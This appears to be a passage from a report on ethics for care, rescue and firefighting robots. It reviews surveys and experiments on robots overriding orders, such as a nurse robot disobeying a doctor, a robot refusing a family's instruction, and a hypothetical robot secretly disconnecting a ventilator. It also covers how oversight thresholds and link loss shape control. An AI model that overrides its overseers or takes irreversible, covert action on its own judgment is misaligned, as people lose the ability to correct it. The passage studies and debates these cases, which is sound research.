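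Liu prefers a virtue-based model to the better-known Kantian and utilitarian ones. A Kantian robot would have to ask whether every robot could act on the same principle, which might leave it unable to act. A utilitarian robot, which seeks the greatest total benefit, would lack the inhibitions that keep people from harming a few to help many. A virtuous robot would start with a few fixed traits and a large databank of what virtuous people have done, and learn from there.

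The Fullerton answers might help to fill such a databank, but they record what respondents approve of, and nobody has checked whether the respondents are virtuous. Liu's first rule also settles some of the questions in advance. Liu writes that a health-care robot that is loyal to its role should not judge whether a life is worth keeping or help a patient who wants euthanasia. If most respondents thought the robot should help the woman with terminal cancer, the designers would have to overrule either the majority or the rule. If they kept the rule, they could use the survey only to decide matters that the robot's role leaves open.

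Other Confucian ideas support a different design. *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* starts from filial piety, the respect that children owe their parents, which includes a duty to remonstrate with elders when they are wrong. On this view, a care robot should not reinforce a patient's preferences when doing so damages the patient's relationships. Such a robot would sometimes argue with its patient, regardless of what surveys found people wanted.

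### From answers to behaviour

A much smaller project got as far as a working robot. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes how the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, asked eight people how a delivery robot should behave when it needs a lift that someone else is using or waiting for. The twelve scenarios varied whether the person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair, whether they were inside or outside the lift, and whether the robot's mail was urgent. Respondents ranked four behaviours for each scenario: giving way, standing still, asking the person to get out, and explaining the errand and asking whether the person was in a hurry.

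The researchers used these rankings to train a learning program. It tried different behaviours in each scenario, receiving the largest reward for the one respondents ranked highest and the largest penalty for the one they ranked lowest, until it reliably chose the highest-ranked one. The team then programmed a PR2, a robot made by Willow Garage, to detect which scenario best fitted its situation and act accordingly. With urgent mail it talked to the person, and with ordinary mail it gave way, whether or not the person was in a wheelchair.

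The project had only twelve scenarios and one favourite response for each, so a printed table would have worked as well as the learning program. It showed that opinions can be carried from a questionnaire into a robot's behaviour, but eight people are far too few to show what the public wants. Their favourite response for urgent mail is still informative, because they wanted the robot to involve the person affected by asking, rather than work out for itself who deserved the lift.

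*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), by researchers at Georgia Tech and Penn State, describes surveys that asked lay people and ethics experts whether a robot may deceive an older adult sorting pills or a child playing a game. The lay people gave their own ethical choices, and the experts worked out which choices followed from formal theories such as utilitarianism. When the adult and the child were both performing badly, the lay answers and those based on most of the theories were cautious about deception in the riskier pill task.

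People are more tolerant of a robot's lie when it spares someone pain. Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?* reports on a survey of 498 people, who tended to accept a robot telling a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon. They were less accepting when a robot concealed a camera or pretended to feel pain to get out of work. A robot trained only on the pill study would be stricter than one trained only on the Alzheimer's case, although the two sets of answers are compatible.

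### Ordered to medicate by force

The most detailed evidence about care robots comes from experiments with vignettes, short stories that differ between groups of participants in one or two details. *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, uses a vignette set in 2035. A patient refuses medicine, but a doctor has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. As far as the nurse knows, the medicine is not absolutely necessary. The nurse is either a woman or a robot, and either medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor and respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 7.

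| Experiment | Participants | What else varied | How far the robot scored below the human for using force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic story | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
| Competence | 981 | Whether the nurse was good at the job | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| Outcome | 267 | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| Chain of command | 500 | Whether the doctor was a person or an AI | Lower, with no clear difference between the two doctors |

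Participants generally rated nurses who respected the refusal above those who used force. When they disobeyed the order, robot and human nurses scored about the same in most comparisons. A robot that followed the order always scored lowest.

Participants made an exception for an incompetent human nurse. They rated her 0.35 points higher when she obeyed the doctor than when she disobeyed, presumably because they trusted the doctor's judgement over hers. They still preferred an incompetent robot to disobey, which is odd, since a robot that keeps making mistakes seems poorly suited to overruling a doctor.

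Laakasuo and colleagues mention other explanations for the results. Participants may be more tolerant of disobedience in a robot, or they may favour humane treatment from anyone. The story also makes disobedience easy to approve of, because readers learn that the medicine isn't strictly needed. A real robot that refused an order would have to rely on its own estimate, and the doctor might know something it did not.

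Before the experiments, an anthropologist on the team read the forced-medication story to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Most reacted with fear or aversion. The patient's loss of control upset them, and many forgot that the nurse was a robot. Residents who needed the most care minded somewhat less and supposed they would get used to anything. Some thought force from a human would be worse, because a human would know what she was doing. Others preferred a human because she could explain herself, and one 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could at least ask the doctor what the order meant.

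About two thirds of the residents held the doctor or the programmer responsible for the robot's act and insisted that the robot was not to blame. So the residents were describing a machine that could hurt them but could neither discuss the matter nor answer for it afterwards. Much of this complaint would also apply to a robot that made the right decision without discussing it.

*Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the story without physical force. Its 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, each read one of eight vignettes about a home nurse called Lena, who was again either human or a robot. Her patient is physically ill but of sound mind, and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, then either respects the decision or says the patient will have to take the medicine.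 The table gives the average ratings out of 7.

| Rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants again found it more acceptable to respect the refusal, but this time whether Lena was a robot made no significant difference to moral acceptance. Removing the force is the most likely explanation, but the two studies differ in several ways, so it may not be the only one. People may object far more to a machine that holds a patient down than to one that argues. Participants did, however, assign the robot less moral responsibility than the human (3.30 against 4.44).

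Participants liked the Lena who gave way, but the lower half of the table shows that they thought her slightly less competent and less trustworthy than the one who insisted. These gaps are small compared with the difference in warmth. Still, a hospital that asked only which robot was acceptable would choose the deferential one, but it might choose the insistent one if it asked which robot patients would trust with their health.

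### Patient or supervisor

When the doctor in Laakasuo and colleagues' story is human, a person has authorised the treatment, so the robot that uses force has a human in the loop in the ordinary sense. Yet it received the worst ratings in the study. Adding another approval step would not help if the same doctor gave the approval. If the patient were the overseer for this choice, the robot that respected the refusal would no longer be disobedient. Designers who promise human control therefore need to specify who has that control, and these participants leaned towards letting competent adults decide about their own medicine.

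People's views on whether a care robot should obey a patient may depend on who owns the robot. In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative polled readers about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who orders her care robot to fetch a drink against her doctor's advice, and Jack, a severely obese stroke patient who wants junk food. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) gives the results from 325 responses. More than three quarters thought the robot should comply at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but under half thought so if someone else did. Almost half of those who answered "always" for a robot the patient owned switched to "never" when it belonged to someone else.

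Yet when the pollsters asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly. A robot trained on responses to the cases would learn to consider who owns it, but responses to the general question would give it no clear guidance. Ownership is also an uncomfortable basis for deciding whether a patient may drink in her own home. A hospital that lends out a robot has a say over its equipment, but that doesn't obviously give it a say over whether the patient drinks. One respondent suggested that the patient and the doctor go through the programming together, which would at least reveal any disagreement before the robot arrived.

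People also seem to hold military robots less strictly to the chain of command than they hold humans. Malle and co-workers, cited by Laakasuo and colleagues, found that people blamed a military robot less than a human pilot for refusing an order to launch a missile strike. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest from their own results that being able to disregard some orders may matter more than following orders in making a machine's conduct fit human values.

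A robot that can refuse cruel orders might also refuse sensible ones, and the experiments don't measure how often either would happen. The risk depends a good deal on what the robot does after refusing. If a nursing robot declines to use force and calls someone, most options remain available. The Fullerton questionnaire includes robots that would go much further, such as one that would secretly disconnect a ventilator because of something a patient once told it. If that robot has misunderstood, no one can correct the mistake. A designer could reasonably build robots that can refuse orders and call for help but cannot take irreversible steps against their overseer's wishes.

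Even this arrangement needs a person willing to help. The 94-year-old woman's adult children bought the robot, which is supposed to report emergencies to them. When it does, they tell it to let her die. To save her, the robot has to refuse the order and either revive her or get medical help from someone the family did not choose. Calling an ambulance would be easy to defend as part of a care robot's role, and it would leave the medical decisions to people with no personal stake in the outcome.

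### Objections to training robots on opinion

A majority of respondents can be wrong, and a robot trained on their answers will repeat their mistakes. Even if most respondents favoured rescuing the rich before the poor, that would not be a reason to program a robot to do so. Liu and Bai tell participants that no question has a "right" answer, but they also hope that the answers will teach machines to make the right decisions. Without an explanation of how such answers can teach right decisions, the training data only record opinions.

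Defenders can reply that someone has to set the rules, and that a large public survey has more authority than a programmer who privately decides whom a robot rescues. Anyone can also inspect the survey's results and dispute them. This is a good argument for consulting people, but their answers need not be final. A health service could first fix certain limits, such as never counting social status, and then use public opinion to choose among the remaining options. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, similarly treat survey data as a description of what people prefer and want constraints based on rights alongside it.

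Asking respondents for reasons as well as answers would help only a little. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a cross-cultural study, found that caregivers frequently gave the same ethical considerations both for and against care robots, so knowing that a respondent cares about dignity is not enough to predict whether she will favor or oppose them.

Preferences also vary between countries. Ng and Kasneci use the Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey in which some 2.3 million people made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Among 117 countries ranked from 0 (weakest preference) to 1 (strongest), the United States scored 0.68 for saving the larger group and Japan scored 0. Japanese respondents still favoured the larger group on balance, but less strongly than people in any other ranked country. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that choices about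 car crashes may not carry over to care homes.

Ng and Kasneci then tested whether large language models, which now control some social robots, reflect such differences. Four models, all since overtaken by newer ones, made 57,600 choices about whom a robot should help first, such as one distressed care home resident or three. They wrote the prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish to match four countries. The models reflected the national differences poorly, though they did nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. Including contrasting examples from different cultures in the prompts improved the results most consistently. On this evidence, developers can't use a model as a substitute for surveying local people.

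One way to handle cultural difference is to adjust each robot to the place where it works. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) gave a simulated elder-care robot an adjustable character, showed that changing this character altered how the robot treated a resident, and asked ethicists to look for shortcomings in its responses. Robohub wrote of its survey on Annie, the woman who refuses her medication, that if opinions varied widely, the user might have to tune the robot substantially before it started work. Tuning accommodates the variation but again raises the question of who should decide, because Annie, her daughter and her doctor may each want a different setting.

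People may also choose differently in a questionnaire than they would in the situation itself. Liu describes research by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which participants approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to buy one that protected its passengers. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own work, where each participant judged a single story and might have answered differently if asked outright which robot they wanted.

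The questionnaire answer may still be the right one despite a gap of this kind. People make some decisions in advance because they expect to be frightened or partial later, and a rule for rescuing strangers might well be fairer if nobody writes it while their own child needs rescuing. The car buyers are a harder case, because they had time to think and still wanted others to take a risk they would not take themselves.

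Hindsight causes a different distortion. In the experiment where the patient sometimes died the next day, participants rated the nurse's decision lower after a death, although the story did not link the death to the decision. A robot has to act before anyone knows the outcome. If its designers trained it on judgements of past incidents, it would learn to avoid decisions that had merely been unlucky. The Fullerton assisted-suicide scenarios avoid this problem because they stop before the robot acts.

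The most practical difficulty is that no list of scenarios can cover every situation. The PR2 matched each situation to the nearest of twelve cases, so it would presumably have treated a lost child in the lift as a person with empty hands. The sixty Fullerton scenarios cover more situations, but a real patient may combine the age of one character with the illness of another and the family of a third. Liu replies that virtues carry over to new situations better than a list of rules, because a robot can base its choice on what a trustworthy carer would do. The robot would still be extrapolating from examples, and its choice would reflect the public's answers less as situations differed more from those examples.

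A robot could instead estimate how closely its situation resembles those in the survey, follow the survey results when the match is close, and hand the decision to a person when it is poor. This suits a care home, where someone is usually available. It is much harder to arrange in a disaster, where unfamiliar situations are most common and the connection to an overseer is most likely to fail.

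## Search robots with and without a human operator

The first reported use of a search robot in a real disaster was at the World Trade Center in 2001, according to *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021). Rescuers have since sent robots to earthquakes, mudslides, mine accidents and nuclear disasters. People controlled most of these robots, although robots that handle some of their own movement were becoming more common.

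In 2016, Chiou, Stolkin and colleagues also found that operators at hazardous sites such as Fukushima worked through interfaces that had changed little in 30 years. Several field studies of search and rescue had called for more autonomy, but autonomous software was not yet robust enough for such cluttered and uncertain places.

A parking garage that collapsed in Manhattan in 2023 is a typical case. Rescuers were reluctant to stay in the damaged building, so they sent in drones and a doglike robot to inspect it, look for survivors and check that crews could safely return. Kleiner reports in *Why The Future Of Disaster Relief Will Rely On Robots* that the robot dog fell over on the rubble, but that the mayor called the robots a success because they had ensured that nobody overlooked a survivor.

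Steering a search robot involves moral choices, and software that takes over the steering also makes those choices. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) breaks down one simulated search. The operator spots a survivor through a ground robot's camera, records the position and approaches slowly while checking heat sensors for other casualties. The operator speeds up when the way looks clear. When debris then blocks the route, the operator decides not to spend time getting a drone's help, judges the debris dangerous and steers around it, putting stability ahead of speed. These decisions weigh the need to reach the survivor quickly against the robot's safety and the needs of people not yet found.

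### The same search with and without steering

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy in 16 Real-World Search*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) compared robot searches with and without a human operator. They used robots that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and its partners had built for the Subterranean Challenge. DARPA, the US military research agency, ran this contest, in which robot teams searched tunnels and caves for hidden objects.

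Four of the 16 missions were earlier, hour-long cave runs. All four had an operator, who drove the robots by hand only 3.6% of the time. The comparison uses the other 12 missions, which were 30-minute runs on an outdoor test site in Brisbane. Two expert operators each searched three courses with three or four ground robots, then watched the robots search the same course by themselves. Each course contained 16 objects, including ropes, helmets, drills and one mannequin that represented a survivor. Each report earned a point if the object's name was correct and its reported location was within five metres.

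The detectors produced many false alarms, so the operator stayed in the loop for reports, checking the robots' detections before submitting them even in the autonomous runs. For movement, the operator was on the loop in the first run of each pair but could not intervene in the second, when only safety staff with an emergency stop could halt a robot. The study therefore tests the value of only one part of human oversight, steering the robots.

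| Course | Operator | Objects found with steering | Objects found without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |

Robinson and colleagues report totals of 90 out of 96 with steering and 81 without. The individual runs without steering add up to 79, apparently because the published total includes two objects that the operator classified after time had run out.

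Seven of the 11 extra objects came from a single pair of runs on the second course. An added obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the robots in the autonomous run never properly searched the area beyond it. The operator thought that a short push or a couple of waypoints (map points for a robot to drive to) would have been enough. In the other autonomous run on that course, the robots found 14 objects. These results suggest that an expert operator adds little to most searches but can help substantially when one is going badly. Six pairs of runs are too few to estimate how often that happens. Part of the gap may also come from the rules, which did not let operators correct a wrong label or position in the autonomous runs.

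The robots covered 17,714 square metres with human steering and 15,937 without it. They had two safety incidents with steering and three without, a difference too small to mean much. Human control can also cause accidents. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who distrusted the software took over and made the robots roll, damaging them.

For 70% of the mission time, the operators gave the robots tasks or marked areas to explore first, and the robots worked out how to carry out these instructions. The operators drove robots by hand for about two minutes per run, usually to get through a tight gap or save time near the end. One operator said that a bad mood after trouble with the robots had made him want to intervene more often.

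Steering also distracted operators from incoming images. Operators who steered robots took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to report it. When they could not steer, they took 1 minute 8 seconds to look and another 31 seconds to report. In the first run, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the image until almost 11 minutes into the search and reported it just before 14 minutes. In the matching autonomous run, the robots took more than four minutes to detect the mannequin, but the operator reported it six minutes earlier than in the first run.

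An operator in a real rescue would probably look sooner, because here the mannequin earned one point, the same as a rope, and nobody had told the operators to minimise these delays. However, the operators had just searched the same course, which may have sped up their checks in the second run. The cause of the delay would remain in a real rescue, because the person steering the robots was also the only one who could confirm that a robot had found someone.

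After watching the autonomous runs, the operators trusted the robots more and expected to intervene less. That may be reasonable on similar courses, but the run that found only seven objects is a reason not to rely on the robots in the same way somewhere new.

### Novice and expert operators

Both operators had led about 50 runs and assisted on 50 more, far more practice than most fire crews will have. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, January 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and five experienced users. Each watched the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by placing waypoints. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered as a result.

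Novices intervened earliest, often because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to free itself. The robot did not cover significantly more area after a novice's help than it did alone, but help from the two more experienced groups improved its performance. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, the middle group 4.2 and experienced users 6.8, so confidence is a poor guide to whose interventions a robot should accept.

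In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made steady progress until late in the run, when it chose a long, already explored tunnel instead of a short, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The experiment had only five experienced users and no casualties, and real operators can intervene more than once. Still, it shows that people can interrupt a robot that is doing well and miss its one important mistake.

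Most participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. This works only if the robot can detect that it has a problem, and a robot that enters an already explored tunnel with high confidence cannot detect its mistake. Another problem is that several robots may ask for help at once.

A warning about the surroundings avoids some of this, because the robot doesn't have to judge its own performance. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) had people supervise a real robot in a mock disaster while comparing pairs of 3D shapes. In one of two trials, the display scored signs of human activity, radiation and sensor noise, and sounded an alert when a score rose. With the alerts, the 14 participants in the analysis switched between autonomous and manual control faster and reported a lower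 workload. They did not find significantly more victims, but each trial had only two victims, which left little room for improvement.

### What triage robots report and what medics decide

Once casualties are found, someone has to decide who gets help first. The DARPA Triage Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2026, tested whether drones and ground robots could give medics the information for that decision. Medics currently examine every casualty by hand. DARPA (2026) wants the machines to assess casualties first so that medics can concentrate their hands-on examinations on the priority cases. According to eWeek's *Inside DARPA's High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots*, a member of Carnegie Mellon University's team told IEEE Spectrum that the robots should show where people are, who is most at risk and how responders can reach them.

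Under this arrangement, the medic still decides whom to treat, but the robot's report influences whom the medic examines. If the robot misses internal bleeding and gives a casualty low priority, the medic may not get close enough to notice. Overestimates of severity are easier to catch, because a medic who reaches a supposedly critical patient can see that they are fine.

At the 2025 event, DARPA awarded points for correctly identifying components of an injury and deducted points for wrong reports. The leading system, DART, scored 536 in one scenario and 192 in the other, so a system that does well in one disaster may do much worse in the next. Penalties discourage guessing, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a system avoids the most dangerous mistakes unless the penalties reflect medical harm.

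RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the DARPA Triage Challenge final and its $1.5 million prize with custom-built drones and three Spot robot dogs. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a simulated tornado at an open-air market with 54 casualties. Some were in collapsed buildings, basements or cars, and others were walking around asking for help.

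The final tested accurate reporting and usefulness to medics separately. One part tested whether the machines could locate casualties, assess them quickly, evaluate their injuries and measure vital signs. In the other, DARPA scored how well robots and medics worked together. Battelle, which built DART, says that medics who tested it in staged emergencies praised it highly, but a developer's report of praise is weaker evidence than a measurement of whether the right patients received treatment sooner.

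### Ethical choices during a search

There is little research on the ethics of rescue robots. Battistuzzi and colleagues started with 429 papers and found only six that dealt with the subject in any depth. One of them, by Harbers and co-workers (2017), drew on three workshops with a total of 23 participants, mainly to find out what firefighters value and what worries them about robots. The concerns in this literature are mostly predictions, and nobody has measured how often the predicted problems arise in real rescues.

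A robot's route can determine who gets found first. Battistuzzi and colleagues describe an example by Brandão and co-workers, in which a drone searches for victims and delivers medicine from a base in the city centre. Many students live nearby, so its first flights find many people, but most are young and more likely to survive anyway. Older people farther out wait longer, although nobody programmed the drone to prefer the young. Sending it first to those at greatest risk would require data about where they live, and its flight path might then reveal information about them. The order in which a robot reports the victims it has found raises the same question of fairness.

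Stopping a search is a moral choice because it may mean abandoning someone. A person can weigh the chance of finding another survivor against the danger to the crew and the need for help elsewhere. A robot may stop because it has run out of tasks. In the Brisbane run that found seven objects, one robot got past a narrow point, but its software generated no task on the other side. If a casualty had been lying there, the robot would have left them behind without anyone deciding that it should. Before rescuers conclude that a building is empty, they need to know which parts the robots did not cover.

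Harbers and co-workers warn that meeting a robot could shock someone wounded and lost under a collapsed building, especially with no people around. They also worry that overestimating robots could create false hope of rescue. A robot that says "help is on the way" may calm the person, but it has no basis for saying so until a crew has agreed to come. It could truthfully say that it has recorded the person's position and will report it. If the communication link works, a medic could speak through the robot instead, though Harbers and co-workers expect communicating this way to make triage and medical advice harder.

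Sending a robot in place of a firefighter shifts risk from the rescuer to the casualty. The robot may be worse than a firefighter at understanding the scene, handling objects and reassuring the person. It may also malfunction, or fail to recognise someone and run into them. Sending a robot is easiest to defend when nobody would otherwise go in, as in the Manhattan garage. The decision is harder when a crew could enter at moderate risk, and the robot's operator should not make it alone.

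Robots also record victims' injuries and rescuers' stress levels. Harbers and co-workers think the benefits of collecting this information in an emergency outweigh the harm, as long as it stays within professional rescue organisations and is used only for the rescue.

### When the link is slow or lost

A remote overseer can make these choices only while connected to the robot. According to The Robot Report, the team that won the DARPA Robotics Challenge, an earlier contest for disaster robots, designed its software for low bandwidth, while the runner-up let an operator take control when the robot seemed stuck. The runner-up's approach depends more on a good connection. One of the Brisbane operators similarly found that driving by hand was faster only when communications were good.

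Delay can also make a veto useless. Suppose a robot announces its plan and acts after ten seconds unless the overseer cancels it. If the announcement takes six seconds to arrive and the reply takes another six, the robot will act before even an instant veto reaches it. The human is then out of the loop for that choice, even though the overseer's screen still shows a cancel button. The robot could avoid this by measuring the delay and extending the countdown, or by requiring approval when the link is too slow for a veto.

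If the link fails completely, the robot has to wait, retreat or act on authority it was given beforehand. For example, it might find a conscious man pinned under a beam in a basement, five minutes' drive from where it lost its signal and with unexplored rooms ahead.

Waiting leaves the decision to the overseer and gives the man some company. But nobody outside knows he is there, and the signal may never return unless someone extends the network. Most of the harm from waiting falls on the man and anyone in the rooms ahead.

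If the robot retreats, it can report what it found in five minutes and be back with instructions in ten, plus however long the overseer takes to decide. But the man sees it leave, the other rooms stay unsearched, and the robot might get stuck on the way. The CSIRO robots had a milder version of this behaviour. They explored without instructions, travelled back towards base until they had uploaded their data, and returned when their batteries ran low. They also exchanged data, so one robot could carry another's findings out, and they could drop relay nodes to extend the network. Robinson and colleagues placed the nodes in advance for the Brisbane runs, so those results provide little evidence about searches in which the link fails.

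A robot saves the most time when it acts on authority given in advance. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that teams agree before a mission on which tasks a robot may do alone, when its autonomy should change and who is morally and legally responsible for its actions. For example, the robot might search a building by itself, but if it had to choose between watching a target building and helping to evacuate a civilian, it should ideally pass the choice to a human teammate. The plan also needs an instruction for when no teammate answers. The same applies to any robot that hands over morally sensitive choices, including the simulated firefighting robot in the next case.

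Prior authority may be out of date when the robot acts on it. Since the link failed, the overseer may have learned that another crew is on its way to the man, or that the ceiling is about to collapse. Harbers and co-workers add that it may be unclear who is responsible when a robot acts without supervision. With an agreed plan, it is at least clear who authorised the action, even if that person could not have foreseen the conditions in this basement.

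As with care robots, a rescue robot acting alone should take only steps that someone can correct later. It could mark the man's position, tell him truthfully what it is going to do and drop a relay node. Lifting the beam could kill him, so the robot should leave that to a crew. The people who write the plan have to decide in advance, without knowing who will be in the basement, how long the robot should search the unexplored rooms before it turns back with the news. If they allow two more minutes, for example, the robot might find a second casualty, but help for the first would be delayed.

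## A firefighting robot that hands sensitive decisions to a person

A robot that hands over morally sensitive decisions first has to recognise them. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested two simulated firefighting robots. Before an important decision, each robot predicts the decision's moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the robot hands the decision to its overseer. Otherwise it decides by itself, though the overseer can still override it. The overseer is therefore in the loop for decisions above the threshold and on the loop for the rest. Each of the 72 participants worked with both robots, which differed only in their thresholds.

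The simulation is based on the work of the Rotterdam fire brigade, which sends a robot into buildings too dangerous for firefighters. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) explain in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* that such robots carry thermal cameras, laser and temperature sensors and a fire hose, and that firefighters mostly drive them by remote control. But the simulated robots searched the building, fought fires and evacuated people with mild injuries without anyone steering them.

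### Four decisions and four formulas

The robots scored only four kinds of decision, each with its own formula. Every formula started from a fixed value and added or subtracted an amount for each relevant fact.

| Decision | Starting value | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire | 0.37 | +3.74 if the number of victims is unknown, +4.63 for one victim, +4.65 for several; +0.39 if the source of the fire is unknown; +0.002 per minute until collapse |
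| Put out the fire or evacuate first | 2.20 | +0.31 per victim; +1.73 if the source is unknown; −0.41 if smoke spreads at normal speed, −2.22 if slowly |
| Send in firefighters to find the source | 3.58 | +2.27 if the number of victims is unknown, +3.76 for one, +3.26 for several; −0.020 per minute until collapse; −0.61 if the temperature is above the safety limit, −1.48 if below it |
| Send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim | 6.47 | −0.050 per minute until collapse; −1.91 if the temperature is below the safety limit; −0.48 if the victim is close to the source |

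The facts came from expert firefighters, who named the four they considered most important for each decision. Verhagen and colleagues then wrote two versions of each decision with different facts and gave them to 54 survey respondents, who rated the moral sensitivity of each from 0 to 6 and described what would have raised or lowered their rating. The researchers used linear regression, which finds the weights that best fit a set of ratings, to turn the answers into the four formulas. They dropped one of the firefighters' facts, how long the fire had been burning, because it did not significantly predict the ratings.

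The formulas draw on 1,153 data points, but 54 people rating eight situations produce only 432 ratings. Most of the rest presumably came from the changes that respondents described. This matters most for the rescue formula. In both versions of the rescue decision, the building would collapse in 30 minutes, so the formula's weight on time must come from alternatives that respondents imagined.

Some of the weights are surprising if moral sensitivity means how much is at stake. When the robot chooses between searching and firefighting, several victims add almost exactly as much to the score as one. Sending firefighters to find the source scores half a point lower with several victims than with one, and it scores highest when the temperature is close to the safety limit rather than above it. Respondents may have been rating how hard the choice was. If a building is clearly too hot to enter, the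 decision is easy even though lives depend on it. A robot using this formula would ask a person about close calls and make some grave decisions itself when they look clear-cut. That may be a sensible division of work, but the term "moral sensitivity" suggests a different one.

The first formula also has an awkward consequence for a robot with a threshold of 5.0. The robot asks its overseer whether to keep searching if it knows that at least one victim is inside, because the score is then always just above 5.0. If it doesn't know whether anyone is inside, the score can never exceed 4.80, so it decides alone whether to stop searching.

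### Choosing the thresholds

The survey also asked how comfortable respondents would feel if the robot made each decision, from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable). Comfort fell as moral sensitivity rose, and the regression line crossed from positive to negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues treated 4.2 as the appropriate threshold and gave the cautious robot a threshold of 3.5 and the more independent one a threshold of 5.0. Each robot hands over any decision that scores above its threshold. The researchers chose 3.5 and 5.0 because both are roughly the same distance from 4.2 and are easy to grasp as a half or whole number.

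No robot in the experiment used 4.2 as its threshold, so the results can show what happens when a robot asks more or less often than it would at 4.2, but not whether 4.2 is the best threshold. It is also an average, so some respondents would have been uncomfortable well below it.

### Working through a rescue

For a critically injured victim, the formula for moral sensitivity (M) is:

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety limit) − 0.48 (if the victim is close to the source of the fire)

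R is the number of minutes until the building collapses. In a hot building with the victim far from the source, the last two terms don't apply, and only time matters.

| Minutes until collapse | Calculation | Score | Cautious robot (3.5) | Independent robot (5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6.47 − 3.50 | 2.97 | Decides | Decides |
| 40 | 6.47 − 2.00 | 4.47 | Hands over | Decides |
| 20 | 6.47 − 1.00 | 5.47 | Hands over | Hands over |

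Under these conditions, the cautious robot starts handing over the decision at 59 minutes and the independent robot at 29. The 70-minute case only illustrates the formula. No participant faced it, because the temperature in the simulation did not pass the safety limit until 50 minutes before collapse.

If the building is cooler than the safety limit, the score cannot exceed 4.56 even at the moment of collapse, so the independent robot never hands a rescue decision to a person. It would decide by itself whether to send a firefighter into a building two minutes from collapse. The cautious robot would ask a person, but only from 21 minutes onward.

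The formula also makes the robot ask for help when delay is most dangerous, because the score rises as time runs out. In the simulation, a minute of building time lasted six seconds, so an overseer who thought for half a minute used up five minutes of the victim's time. This speed-up wouldn't apply in a real fire, but a real overseer may need longer to work out what is happening inside. A robot could reduce this problem by predicting when its score will cross the threshold and warning the overseer beforehand.

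### What happened in the experiment

Participants saw each building from above as a grid with 14 offices, some of them on fire. They worked with the robot through buttons and a message window, which also displayed the relevant facts and the predicted sensitivity. Each building could stand for 150 simulated minutes, or 15 minutes of real time. Firefighters turned back whenever a participant sent them somewhere too dangerous, so a bad decision could waste time but not kill a firefighter.

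| Measure | Cautious robot | Independent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions given to the participant | 70.62% | 18.58% |
| Moral trust, from 0 to 7 | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Trust in the robot's ability, from 0 to 7 | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Human control score, from 0 to 100 | 50.58 | 46.90 |

Moral trust is the average rating on words such as "ethical" and "sincere", and trust in ability is the average rating on words such as "capable" and "reliable". The cautious robot scored slightly but significantly higher on moral trust and human control. The difference in trust in ability was not significant. Participants also said they agreed more with how the cautious robot divided the decisions, and they changed its arrangement less often.

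Only 38 of the 72 participants (52.78%) noticed a difference between the robots, although one had given them nearly four times as large a share of the decisions as the other. Of those 38, 22 preferred the cautious robot, 11 preferred the independent one and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to giving the robot more autonomy. The ratings from all participants support this, but fewer than a third of them expressed that preference. The failure to notice is arguably more important, because an overseer who can't tell that a robot is keeping most of the decisions is unlikely to realise that its threshold is too high.

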